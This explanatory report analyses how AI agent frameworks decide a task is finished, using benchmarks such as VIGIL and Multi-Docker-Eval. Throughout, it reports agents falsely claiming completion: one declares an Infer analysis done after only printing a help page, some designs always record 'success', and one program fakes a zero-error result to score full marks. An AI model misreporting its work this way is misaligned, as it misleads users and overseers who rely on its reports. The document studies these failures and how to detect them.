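# Premature completion claims in AI agent frameworks, and why automated validation is hard

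## How an agent framework decides that a task is finished

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands and edit code, often for dozens of steps with nobody approving each one. An ordinary program called the agent framework, or scaffold, passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and at some point stops and hands over the result. An agent makes a premature completion claim when it signals that an unfinished task is done. If the framework accepts that claim without a proper check, it delivers broken work as finished. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's /goals separates the agent that works* describes a coding agent that declared itself done although it had never compiled several pieces of the code, a mistake that took days to catch.

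### The loop

The framework first sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either plain text or a tool call, such as a shell command to run. If the reply is a tool call, the framework runs it, appends the output (the observation) to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers.

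Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for building on the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes an example session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads and edits the code, then runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next message reports this and contains no tool request, so the loop ends and the framework labels the result "success".

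The loop did not require the second test run; the agent chose to do it. If the agent had skipped the run and written the same closing sentence, the loop would have ended in the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, states that the program mechanically executes tools and calls the model again, while the model decides when to stop.

### Containers, setup scripts and exit codes

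The example from here on is a user asking an agent to install Infer, a program that searches source code for bugs, and run it on Checkstyle, an open-source Java project. The agent installs Infer, runs `infer --help`, sees the help page, and declares success without having analysed any code. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) lists this among the common ways agents stop too early.

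Agents usually do such work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs, so that a faulty installation can't damage the host machine and other people can start from the same state. Docker is the best-known software for this. A Dockerfile is a text file that lists the base image to start from (for example, one with a given version of Python or Java) and the commands to run on top of it. Docker follows the list to build an image, and a container is a running copy of that image. In this report, a setup script is any set of commands that installs a project's dependencies and makes the project runnable. It is often a Dockerfile but can be a plain shell script. For Infer and Checkstyle, the script must install Infer's many dependencies and fully build Checkstyle before Infer can start.

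When a command ends, it returns a number called the exit code. By convention, zero means the command met no error, and any other number means something went wrong. Frameworks rely on exit codes because a program can read them without understanding the output. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes RepoLaunch, a framework that prepares containers for old versions of software projects and gives its agent both the exit code and the output after every command. But an exit code covers only the command that returned it. For example, `infer --help` correctly returns zero after printing a help page.

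### Fail-to-pass tests

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of a project and compare the results with expected values. Most suites pass on most days, so a passing suite is weak evidence that anyone has repaired a particular bug. For that, one needs a test that the bug breaks. Suppose a website has this function for working out how many pages a list will fill:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
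    return items // per_page
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. Ten items at four per page should take three pages, and the function returns two, so the last two items vanish from the site. The fix is to round up:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return math.ceil(items / per_page)
```

A test that expects `page_count(10, 4)` to equal 3 is a fail-to-pass test, because it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A test that expects `page_count(8, 4)` to equal 2 is a pass-to-pass test, because it passes on both versions. An agent might try to fix the bug by adding one to the old result. Ten items would then correctly give three pages, so the fail-to-pass test would pass, but eight items would also give three pages, so the pass-to-pass test would fail.

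Benchmarks find such tests by running a project's suite before and after a fix by the project's developers. Zhang and colleagues keep a bug for their benchmark only if at least one test goes from failing to passing, and they repeat the runs several times to exclude tests with inconsistent results. This method requires a known correct fix. The Infer task has none, so somebody has to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a real analysis, such as an Infer report that names Checkstyle's own source files.

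### Stopping rules, from weakest to strongest

A framework can end a run on many grounds, and they differ in how easily wrong work gets past them.

The weakest method is a limit on steps, time or money. Bouzenia and colleagues allowed 120 cycles, two dollars and five hours per task, and counted any run that reached a limit as failed. Anthropic's software sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer asks for one, and returns an error label when a run reaches it. Not every framework treats reaching the limit as a failure. RepoLaunch sends the agent's container on for verification whether the agent runs out of steps or declares the task finished. A limit stops runs that would otherwise never end, but it doesn't catch the help-page run, which ends before reaching one.

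A framework may also rely on the agent's own declaration that it has finished. Codex and Claude Code accept any reply without a tool request as that declaration. The small research framework mini-SWE-agent requires a more deliberate signal. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), it treats a task as submitted when a command's output begins with a set phrase. An agent can produce that phrase with a single `echo` command, whatever state the work is in.

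GitHub uses two separate signals. One always fires when the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. The other fires when the model explicitly marks the task as complete. In the unattended mode of the Copilot agent, if the loop ends without the second signal, the framework inserts a message telling the model to keep working and not to mark the task complete while errors or steps remain. This should help with agents that stop halfway through. It does little about the help-page agent, which would mark its task complete, and the framework would accept that without checking.

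A stricter framework requires some command to exit without error, but the value of this check depends on the command. If the condition is only that Infer starts, displaying its help page is enough to meet it. Requiring the test suite to exit with code 0 is a far better check for a bug fix, but it doesn't show whether Infer ever analyzed Checkstyle. A good check can also fail to block the agent if it is set up incorrectly. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run at fixed moments, including when the agent finishes. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a script that exits with code 2 blocks the action, but on most events any other nonzero code lets it proceed unless the user has configured the hook otherwise or the script returns a structured decision. Test runners commonly return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that runs one directly and passes its exit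 code along unchanged may not stop the agent from finishing.

A framework can also hand the workspace to a verifying agent, which has a different instruction but may run on the same language model as the agent that did the work. RepoLaunch's verifying agent works out a command for running the project's tests, executes it, and judges from the results whether the tests passed. If some failed, the results go back to the first agent for another attempt. Such an agent might reject the help-page run, since with its own shell it can look for Infer's output folder and find it missing. But it also chooses what to check, and if it chooses to confirm that Infer is installed, it will repeat the first agent's mistake. Two agents on the same model are especially likely to misread a task in the same way.

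AnalysisAgent, the framework that Bouzenia and colleagues built, gives its judge only evidence. When the agent claims to be done, the framework assembles summaries of the earlier stages with the commands that succeeded and failed, recent output from the analysis stage, and the locations of the output files. The judge runs on the same model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's reasoning or the full conversation. It checks that the command targeted the specified project and that the kind of output a finished analysis produces exists. Then it compares the output with an example that a model wrote from the tool's documentation. The help page should fail every check. `infer --help` doesn't mention Checkstyle, and it leaves no report.

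Claude Code offers a looser version of the same idea. The user states a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the model also gives a reason, which the working agent uses as guidance for its next turn. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* makes clear that this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has put in the conversation. If the condition is "Infer runs without errors", the evaluator will approve a run that only printed Infer's help page. If the user instead asks for the list of issues Infer found in Checkstyle's source files, printed in the terminal, the evaluator can check whether that list is there.

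It's debatable whether a judge of this kind should rank above a verifying agent. Only the verifying agent can open the output folder, because the judge has no tools. The judge is more independent of the agent's account of its own work, but less so when the agent decides what goes into the evidence.

The strongest rule is a check that the agent can't edit. For bug fixes, this usually means grading in a fresh container. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, documentation for software that trains coding agents, lists the steps in order: create a clean container from the same image, apply the submitted change, reject it if it breaks the grader's rules, and run the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Anything else left in the agent's own container, such as a stray package that made the tests pass there, doesn't affect the grade. For the Infer task, the equivalent check is to rebuild from the agent's Dockerfile,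 run its scripts, and look for a report on Checkstyle's files. This check would find no such report, regardless of what the agent claimed in its closing message.

Preventing an agent from editing the check on its work is harder than it sounds. An example hook in Anthropic's guide stops the agent's file-editing tools from touching protected files, but the guide warns that the agent can still change those files through shell commands. Keeping the check outside the agent's container is safer. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, did this for a task on a code-hosting site. After every run, they queried the site directly to see whether the branch existed, the file held the new content, the agent had opened a pull request (a proposal to merge its change), and a file count it reported was right. A check can still be wrong even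 when the agent can't reach it. They had begun with a fifth condition, which compared the pull request with a particular issue number, but had to drop it because their own reset routine assigned a new issue number before each run, so no agent could have met the condition.

The same script can be part of the internal judge or an external verifier, depending on whether it runs before or after submission. A rejection before submission can send the agent back to work, while a rejection afterwards lowers the framework's score without giving the agent another try.

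### Four outcomes

Whether the work is right and whether the framework submits it are separate facts, so a run can end in four ways.

| | Submitted as finished | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Work is right | Infer analyses Checkstyle and the framework hands over the report | False rejection, if a judge turned the work down |
| Work is wrong | False acceptance: the help page goes out as a finished analysis | The framework reports a failure, correctly |

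A framework's log records whether it submitted a result, but an external verifier is needed to determine whether that result is correct. The commit rate is the share of tasks for which the framework submits a result, whether or not it is correct, so it includes the help page.

When an agent completes a task but never submits the result, the success is easy to overlook because the run looks like any other failure. Bouzenia and colleagues describe a run in which mini-SWE-agent had to apply the Clang Static Analyzer, a bug-finding tool for C programs, to the data-transfer program curl. The agent lost 17 of its 25 steps to installation commands that blocked one another, but it eventually ran the analyzer and correctly reported three warnings. Then a leftover status message about cleaning up Docker led it to conclude that its environment had broken, and the run was recorded as a failure. The agent,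 not a separate judge, had mistaken a success for a failure, an error that people worry about less than a false claim of success.

In another of their runs, an agent had to apply WALA, a library for analysing Java programs, to Checkstyle. It spent all 120 steps trying to build WALA, switching build tools and Java versions and inventing version numbers, and never worked out that the container lacked a C++ compiler toolchain. The step limit ended the run with nothing submitted. The user had paid for 120 steps, but knew that the analysis hadn't been done.

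## Commit rate, verified success and the gap between them

Three numbers determine how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *t* the chance that the internal judge accepts right work, and *f* the chance that it accepts wrong work. Assume for now that the framework makes one attempt per task and that the external verifier makes no mistakes. Then:

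- commit rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*
- verified success rate = *pt*
- claim precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The commit rate exceeds the verified success rate by (1 − *p*)*f*, the share of tasks that end in a false acceptance.

Suppose an agent gets 30% of its attempts right, and its judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 tasks, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 correct attempts and 21 of the 70 incorrect ones. The framework submits 48 results and 27 of them work, so its claim precision is 56%. Anyone who mistakes the commit rate for a success rate will think the framework solves 48% of its tasks instead of 27%.

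### The same judge does worse when the agent does worse

Claim precision depends on *p* as well as on *t* and *f*, which describe the judge. *Odds Law* (2026) rewrites the precision formula in terms of odds. Before judging, the odds that an attempt is right are 3 to 7. Acceptance multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is 3 here, giving 9 to 7, or a precision of 56%. With the same judge, precision would be 88% if the agent were right 70% of the time, and 25% if it were right 10% of the time. Precision measured on easy projects is therefore unlikely to hold on hard ones.

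Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the ordinary tests of two sets of short Python exercises as the judge and much larger hidden test suites as the external verifier. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often than those from stronger models. They speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well. That may be true, but some of the effect is arithmetic, because when a model writes more wrong code, more wrong code passes the same tests.

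### Retrying until the judge accepts

Many frameworks let the agent try again when the judge turns its work down. Write *s* for the commit rate of a single try. The framework reaches try number *k* only if the judge rejected the previous *k* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1). On that try, it submits right work with probability *pt*. Adding this up over *N* independent tries gives a geometric series:

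- commit rate after *N* tries = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*
- verified success after *N* tries = (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same expression for verified success. Dividing it by the commit rate gives *pt*/*s*, the precision of a single try, so more tries don't change precision.

In the example, *s* is 0.48. Five tries raise the commit rate to about 96% and verified success to about 54%. The gap doubles from 21 to 42 points, while precision stays at 56%. With unlimited tries, the framework would submit something for every task and 56% of the submissions would work, which is worse than an agent that gets 60% of tasks right on its first attempt without a judge.

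Retrying can still be worthwhile, since verified success doubled too, but that depends on how much harm a wrong submission does. If a right result earns one point and a wrong one loses one, retrying gives a net gain, because the judge accepts 27 right results for every 21 wrong ones. If a wrong result loses two points, the framework would do better to submit nothing.

Errors also build up when one stage of a task depends on the previous one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) models agents that can't undo a wrong step once they have accepted it. If a setup task had three such stages, each with a precision of 56%, only 18% of the finished results would be correct at every stage.

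### Some tasks are too hard for any number of tries

The calculation so far gives every task the same 30% chance, but real tasks differ, and the agent can never solve some of them. The judge still accepts each wrong attempt at such a task with probability 0.3, so the chance that it accepts at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Now suppose half of the tasks are impossible for the agent, and it gets the other half right 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, and a single try gives exactly the same figures as before. The difference appears only with retries:

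| Tries allowed | Equal difficulty: committed / verified | Half impossible: committed / verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% / 27% | 48% / 27% |
| 2 | 73% / 41% | 70% / 36% |
| 5 | 96% / 54% | 91% / 41% |
| Unlimited | 100% / 56% | 100% / 41% |

With five tries, the gap is 51 points and precision drops to 45%. The agent finishes most of the solvable tasks early, so the later tries go mainly to the impossible ones. By the fifth try, about 95% of the tasks still open are impossible, and only 9% of the work the judge accepts on that try is correct.

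Measured difficulty varies widely between problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. In their Python experiments, Stroebl and colleagues also found that exercises were mostly either easy or hard for a given model, and that the share of wrong code among accepted solutions rose with the number of tries. When they set the penalty for a wrong submission at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

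The 83% figure is probably too high for many real frameworks because it assumes that the judge errs independently on each try. If the agent keeps submitting the same faulty script and the judge always gives it the same verdict, the figure stays at 30%. An agent that learns why the judge rejected its work may fix the underlying fault, which raises *p*, or only the part that the judge flagged, which raises *f*.

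### Three ways to count false claims

Studies of premature claims often give one headline percentage, and it can change a lot with the denominator. Take 100 runs, of which 40 are right, and suppose the agent claims success on all 40. It also claims success on 30 of the 60 wrong runs. The 30 false claims are:

- 30% of runs, which is the gap between commit rate and verified success
- 43% of claims, which is one minus the claim precision
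- 50% of failures, which is *f* when the agent is its own judge

A user who has just read "all done" needs to know what share of completion claims are false. The share of failures that an agent reports as complete is more useful for comparing how candid two agents are when they fail, because it doesn't depend directly on how often they succeed.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives enough data to calculate all three rates. The study covers 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that the job was done. These false claims occurred in 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. If the agents also claimed completion in all 8,146 successful runs, 7% of their completion claims were false. Another 361 failures ended with an ambiguous message, so the true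 figures could be somewhat higher.

### When a false claim raises the score, and when it lowers it

False completion claims inflate a success figure most when the figure comes from the agent itself. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the agent designs that Advani examined always write "success", regardless of the outcome. A dashboard that counted this field would show every finished run of these two designs as a success.

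Data pipelines have the same problem, with longer-lasting effects. A framework such as RepoLaunch can produce environments and examples that other people use to train or test models. If the pipeline keeps everything its internal judge accepts, the share of good material in the collection equals the claim precision, so a precision of 56% would leave almost half the collection faulty.

Pipelines can make this worse by rerunning the check instead of redoing the work. Suppose a check gives random verdicts on the same script, with the same *t* and *f* as before, and the pipeline runs it up to three times, stopping at the first pass. Correct work then passes 99.9% of the time, but wrong work passes 66% of the time, so precision falls from 56% to 39%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun, because otherwise nobody can tell which results passed by luck. It allows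 reruns when the record shows that the work and the check stayed the same and only the environment differed, for example after a machine fault.

Success rates that rest on a model's verdict are really commit rates too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely treat such raw scores as estimates of quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring *t* and *f* on a sample with known answers and then running the commit-rate formula backwards:

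- *p* = (commit rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the running example this gives (0.48 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 30%, which is the true share of correct attempts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The correction is only as good as the measured *t* and *f*, and values measured on one agent may not hold for another. Suppose a second agent is also right 30% of the time, but its wrong work is more convincing, so the judge accepts 40% of it. Its commit rate is 55%. Correcting that rate with the first agent's *t* and *f* gives a success rate of 42%, so the second agent appears 12 points better than the first even though they are equally successful. Such errors grow as *t* and *f* get closer together.

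When hidden tests decide the score, the agent's claim no longer counts towards it. A false claim earns nothing and ends the run, so the agent loses any chance to repair its work. In the earlier example of five tries at equal difficulty, if the judge accepted 90% of right work and no wrong work (*f* = 0), the commit rate and verified success would both be 79%. With *f* at 0.3, the commit rate rises to 96% but verified success falls to 54%. Verified success falls less, from 49% to 41%, when half of the tasks are impossible. With only one try it doesn't fall at all, because the agent had no chance to repair its work anyway.

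More time can turn a failure into a pass. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild engineering software and graded the results with hidden programs. One model's circuit simulator handled none of ten test circuits after 100 turns, but passed when the researchers repeated the task with 200. If the agent had falsely declared itself finished at turn 100 of the longer run, it would have missed that pass. Extra turns don't always help. The same model's logic synthesizer, a program that turns hardware descriptions into circuits, still produced nothing usable with twice the budget.

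A hidden grader's scores can also be inflated if it relies on the agent's own claims. In a fluid-dynamics task, Liu and colleagues asked each program to report how well it conserved mass. One 134-line program contained no solver. It copied formulas from the task description and reported an error of exactly zero. It got full marks once the researchers renamed one field in its output. They concluded that a grader should never score a number the agent reports about itself, and should recompute it from the submitted files.

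### VIGIL: scoring the work and the claim separately

A single success score hides unclaimed successes like the curl run described earlier. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that scores reaching the goal separately from reporting it. The agent sees a house through a first-person camera and can move, look around and click on objects. The simulator gives no signal of whether an action worked. To finish, the agent must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and a program compares the report with the true state of the house.

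VIGIL has 1,000 episodes, 125 in each of eight families. Four families isolate a single skill, such as walking up to a visible object or saying whether a microwave is open. The other four combine skills, so the agent might have to find an object, approach it and switch it on. Each episode is scored on world-state completion (*W*), which is whether the goal holds at the end, and benchmark success (*B*), which also requires a correct report.

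Chen and colleagues ran 20 models. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 37.1% on *B* and InternVL3.5-38B only 17.4%. The main reason is that InternVL3.5-38B filed no report in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal. In most of those 201, it wandered around the house until its steps ran out.

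InternVL3.5-38B scored much lower than Doubao-Seed-1.8 but filed false reports less often, in about 10% of episodes compared with 37%. Its claim precision was also higher. Excluding honest admissions of failure, roughly 64% of its reports were correct, compared with half of Doubao-Seed-1.8's.

The difference between *W* and *B* measures successes without a correct report, not the gap between commit rate and verified success. It can therefore be small even for an agent that claims success in almost every episode. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in 25.2% of episodes and scored 21.1% on *B*, a difference of only 4.1 points, but it filed false reports in 69.9% of episodes. *B* doesn't penalise this, because a failed episode scores zero whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. VIGIL detects the behaviour only because it also counts false reports.

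Among the ten models studied in more detail, between 65% and 88% of false success claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent might have misread the scene or simply used the report to end the episode, but the data are insufficient to tell which.

Giving an agent better information about its actions doesn't necessarily fix its reporting. In a second experiment, agents received feedback from the simulator when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 points on *W* and 13.0 on *B*, so it reported nearly all of its extra successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but episodes without any report rose by 8.5, and its *B* improved by less than one point.

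Some low scores have little to do with judgment. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% on *W* and zero on *B* in episodes about an object's state, because it always answered "success" or "fail" where the grader required a word like "open". The compulsory report may also cause some failures that a plain stop action wouldn't. Still, *W* alone can't show whether an agent knew it had finished. *EmbodiExp* (2026), a later study of how agents reuse experience, runs its agents on VIGIL but reports only *W*.

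## A worked case: RepoLaunch and SWE-Builder

RepoLaunch and SWE-Builder are agent frameworks that turn an unfamiliar software project into a container where its tests run. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the same tasks. RepoLaunch submitted a result for 22.35% of tasks, but had a working result for only 8.85% of all tasks. SWE-Builder submitted a result for 45.92% and had a working one for 30.58%. The paper attributes the gap between RepoLaunch's submissions and its working results to a weaker internal judge. The paper's tables only partly support that explanation, but a later rerun supports it better.

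### The task

Multi-Docker-Eval, released in December 2025, is a benchmark of 334 tasks from 40 open-source repositories in nine programming languages. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. Fu and colleagues chose repositories with 1,000 to 1,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) to avoid very popular projects, and used only code changes proposed after July 2025.

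The framework receives the code as it stood before the fix, a description of the problem, and the developers' correct fix. It must return a Dockerfile and a test script that fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. The external verifier builds the image and runs the script on both versions. It repeats the tests three times to catch unstable results.

So the agent has to build an environment where the bug shows up, but it doesn't have to fix the bug. For the `page_count` bug described earlier, the Dockerfile would install Python and the website's dependencies, and the script would run the ten-item test. If the script ran only the eight-item test, the submission would fail even if the container were perfect.

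Because the framework already has the correct fix, it could run the verifier's check itself before submitting. In principle, a framework could avoid most false acceptances on this benchmark by running the script twice.

Fu and colleagues also tried a fixed list of standard installation commands, such as `pip install -r requirements.txt` for Python, on every project. These commands produced a usable test environment for 67 tasks, which the researchers labelled easy; they labelled the other 267 hard.

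They ran both frameworks with ten models from 2025. Seven have open weights: two DeepSeek models, two versions of Kimi K2, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and Qwen3-235B. The three closed models are Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How each framework decides that it has finished

In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 version of RepoLaunch, the model first looks for files likely to contain setup instructions and picks a base image. A setup agent then works inside the container through a shell and can search the web when it gets stuck. Old projects often break because an installer fetches the newest version of a library, so RepoLaunch limits Python's installer to versions that existed when the code was written.

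The judge is the verifying agent described earlier. If the project's tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container as an image. It considers an environment valid if the project installs from source and its existing test suite passes with few or no failures. A separate stage determines whether any test exposes a particular bug.

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-Builder, which splits the work among four agents. One searches the repository for dependencies and test commands, another writes the Dockerfile, and a third writes the test script. The fourth, the Test Analyst, builds the image, applies the correct fix and runs the script. If everything passes, it accepts the result. Otherwise it reads the error log and sends instructions to the agent whose work needs changing.

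SWE-Builder also keeps a pool of accepted setups and uses them as starting points for nearby versions of the same project. This saves work, but if the Test Analyst accepts a faulty script, the pool can spread the fault to later tasks.

Neither judge requires the script to fail on the unfixed code. A script that only tested `page_count` with eight items could satisfy both.

### Is RepoLaunch's judge weaker?

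Fu and colleagues write that RepoLaunch has a "weaker internal judging mechanism" and often marks a task complete when a person still has to inspect and rewrite the setup or test commands. The table shows their averages alongside some quantities calculated from those averages.

| | RepoLaunch | SWE-Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Commit rate | 22.35% | 45.92% |
| Verified success rate | 8.85% | 30.58% |
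| Gap | 13.5 points | 15.3 points |
| Claim precision | 40% | 67% |
| Share of wrong results accepted | 15% | 22% |

Claim precision is consistent with the explanation, but the last row is evidence against it. That row assumes that both frameworks submitted every right result they produced. Under that assumption, RepoLaunch had wrong results on 91.15% of tasks and submitted them on 13.5% of tasks, or 15% of its wrong results. SWE-Builder had wrong results on 69.42% of tasks and submitted them on 15.3% of tasks, or 22% of its wrong results.

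SWE-Builder therefore accepted a larger share of its wrong results than RepoLaunch did. Its precision is still higher because it produced far more correct results. If RepoLaunch had been right as often as SWE-Builder and still accepted 15% of its wrong results, its precision would have been 75%. If SWE-Builder had been right as rarely as RepoLaunch and still accepted 22% of its wrong results, its precision would have been 31%.

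The assumption about correct results probably doesn't matter much, because RepoLaunch's share would reach 22% only if its judge had rejected more than three-quarters of the correct results.

A more serious problem is that these shares describe the whole framework, not just the judge. Even a lax judge will probably reject an image that won't build at all, but that run still counts here as a wrong result that the framework correctly withheld. RepoLaunch may have produced more of these obvious failures, which would make a lax judge look strict. To compare the judges themselves, one would need to know how many plausible but wrong builds each evaluated and how many it rejected.

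RepoLaunch had lower precision than SWE-Builder with all ten models, but it accepted a smaller share of its wrong results with eight of them. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Builder committed 47.41% and verified 35.53%, a precision of 75%, and accepted 18% of its wrong results. RepoLaunch committed 31.74% and verified 9.88%, a precision of 31%, and accepted 24% of its wrong results.

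The share of wrong results that RepoLaunch accepted also varied widely by model, from 3% with Qwen3 to 27% with DeepSeek-v3.1. Changing the model changes the judge as well as the agent, so it is hard to treat RepoLaunch as having a single judge. With Kimi K2, the share was 27% for the ordinary version and 10% for the version that reasons at length before answering, while verified success fell only from 10.18% to 8.68%. The reasoning version may have been a stricter judge, or it may have run out of steps more often.

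The easy and hard tasks give the clearest evidence that success rates affect precision. SWE-Builder's precision was about 66% on both, while RepoLaunch's was 46% on easy tasks and 33% on hard ones. On the easy tasks, each framework accepted 33% of its wrong results, so the 20-point difference in precision there comes entirely from their success rates, which were 39.10% for SWE-Builder and 21.71% for RepoLaunch.

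SWE-Builder's precision also differed between programming languages. It was 85% on Go projects and 60% on PHP projects, even though the agent accepted similar shares of its wrong results, 21% in Go and 25% in PHP. Go projects mostly use the same build and test tools, so the agent gets many more of them right.

Precision can rise even while a framework accepts more wrong work, as happened with a later model. In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on recorded runs of a framework based on SWE-Factory, keeping only runs with verified results. On Multi-Docker-Eval, training raised verified success from 19.46% to 39.72% and the commit rate from 34.13% to 58.28%. Precision rose from 57% to 68%, but the share of wrong results accepted also rose, from 18% to 31%.

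### Tests that never fail

SWE-Builder's gap has a fairly simple cause. Fu and colleagues sorted its failures into four groups, averaged across models:

| What went wrong | Share of tasks | Submitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The Docker image didn't build | 36.09% | No |
| The test script was missing or wouldn't run | 18.12% | No |
| The test script passed on the unfixed code | 12.70% | Yes |
| Dependencies were missing, so the tests couldn't run | 2.63% | Yes |

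The two kinds of failure that reached the verifier total 15.33 percentage points, which is the whole gap between SWE-Builder's commit rate and its verified success rate. About five in six of its wrong submissions were scripts that passed when they should have failed.

The Test Analyst runs the script only with the correct fix in place, so it can't detect this fault. A later stage of the full SWE-Factory pipeline runs the script both with and without the fix and discards the tasks where the result doesn't change. Guo and colleagues tested SWE-Builder on 671 issues from 12 projects. They report that with GPT-4.1 mini it accepted 384 results, of which 269 were valid, a precision of 70%. With the two other models they tried, precision was 67% and 68%.

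If SWE-Builder had also run each script on the unfixed code and rejected any that passed, its precision on Multi-Docker-Eval would have been 92%. This figure assumes that SWE-Builder gave up after each rejection. In practice, the Test Analyst could have requested a better script, which would have corrected some of the rejected work.

A simple rule based on exit codes is enough to check the extra run. The rule accepts a result if the script returns a nonzero code before the fix and zero after it. Guo and colleagues compared the rule with manual inspection of 1,030 results. It found all 718 genuine fail-to-pass cases and wrongly accepted 60 others.

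In all 60, the tests couldn't run before the fix because something they needed didn't exist yet. One test imported `to_bool`, a function the developers had created as part of their fix. An agent that solved the problem but called its function `to_boolean` would fail that test. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend excluding such cases from benchmarks.

In the Multi-Docker-Eval paper, Fu and colleagues also conclude from the gap between commit rates and verified success that models lack reliable self-assessment in complex software tasks. That may well be true, but most of SWE-Builder's gap is weak evidence for it, because the Test Analyst usually accepted a script that had passed the only check the framework made. A person shown the same test results might have accepted it too.

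### Objections to the comparison

Fu and colleagues tested their own extension of RepoLaunch. The original framework produced a working container but left two further steps to people, and the extension automates both. It searches the agent's past commands to extract a short list for installing the project and running its tests. It also uses a log parser for each language to check the results against the correct fix.

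A container can work even if the commands extracted from its history don't. Suppose the agent installed a missing library during a long session and the extraction step left that command out. The verifying agent would have been right to approve the container, but a new image built from the extracted commands would still fail. Fu and colleagues complain about RepoLaunch's setup and test commands, so at least some of the fault may lie in the extraction step, which they added.

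However, the comparison required some such extension. The benchmark requires a Dockerfile and a test script, and a framework that leaves these for a person to write isn't fully automatic. But of the two frameworks, only SWE-Builder was designed to produce these files.

The step limits may also have hurt RepoLaunch's performance. Fu and colleagues gave its setup agent 30 steps and its verifying agent another 30. RepoLaunch's developers later allowed the setup agent 60 steps on Linux and 90 on Windows. A tight limit probably lowers the share of correct results, and therefore precision.

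The caption of the framework comparison table describes averages over eight models, but the detailed tables list ten, and no choice of eight gives the printed commit rates. Averaging all ten gives 21.83% committed and 8.35% verified for RepoLaunch, and 44.21% and 30.54% for SWE-Builder. The gaps between committed and verified rates are then almost equal, at 13.5 and 13.7 points. SWE-Builder still accepts a larger share of wrong results, 20% against 15%, and has much higher precision, 69% against 38%.

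### The 2026 version of RepoLaunch

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a redesigned framework that works in many languages and on both Windows and Linux. Its Setup Agent builds the project and looks for a way to run the project's existing tests. If most of them pass, the Setup Agent hands the container to a Verify Agent.

The Verify Agent searches the command history for a test command that reports the result of each test separately. It accepts the build if most tests pass, including those for the project's core functions. It gives particular weight to integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. If it rejects the build, it sends a report to the Setup Agent, which can try again up to a retry limit.

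After that, an Organize Agent does much of what Fu and colleagues had to add themselves. It reduces the command history to the minimal list needed to rebuild the project, runs that list in the container, and revises it if something breaks. It also extracts the test commands and writes a small program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures.

People checked 100 builds that the Verify Agent had accepted and found two incomplete, both of which the Organize Agent caught. With a sample this small, the true rate of incomplete builds among accepted ones could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 7%. The sample contained only accepted builds, so the check didn't measure how often the Verify Agent rejects good ones.

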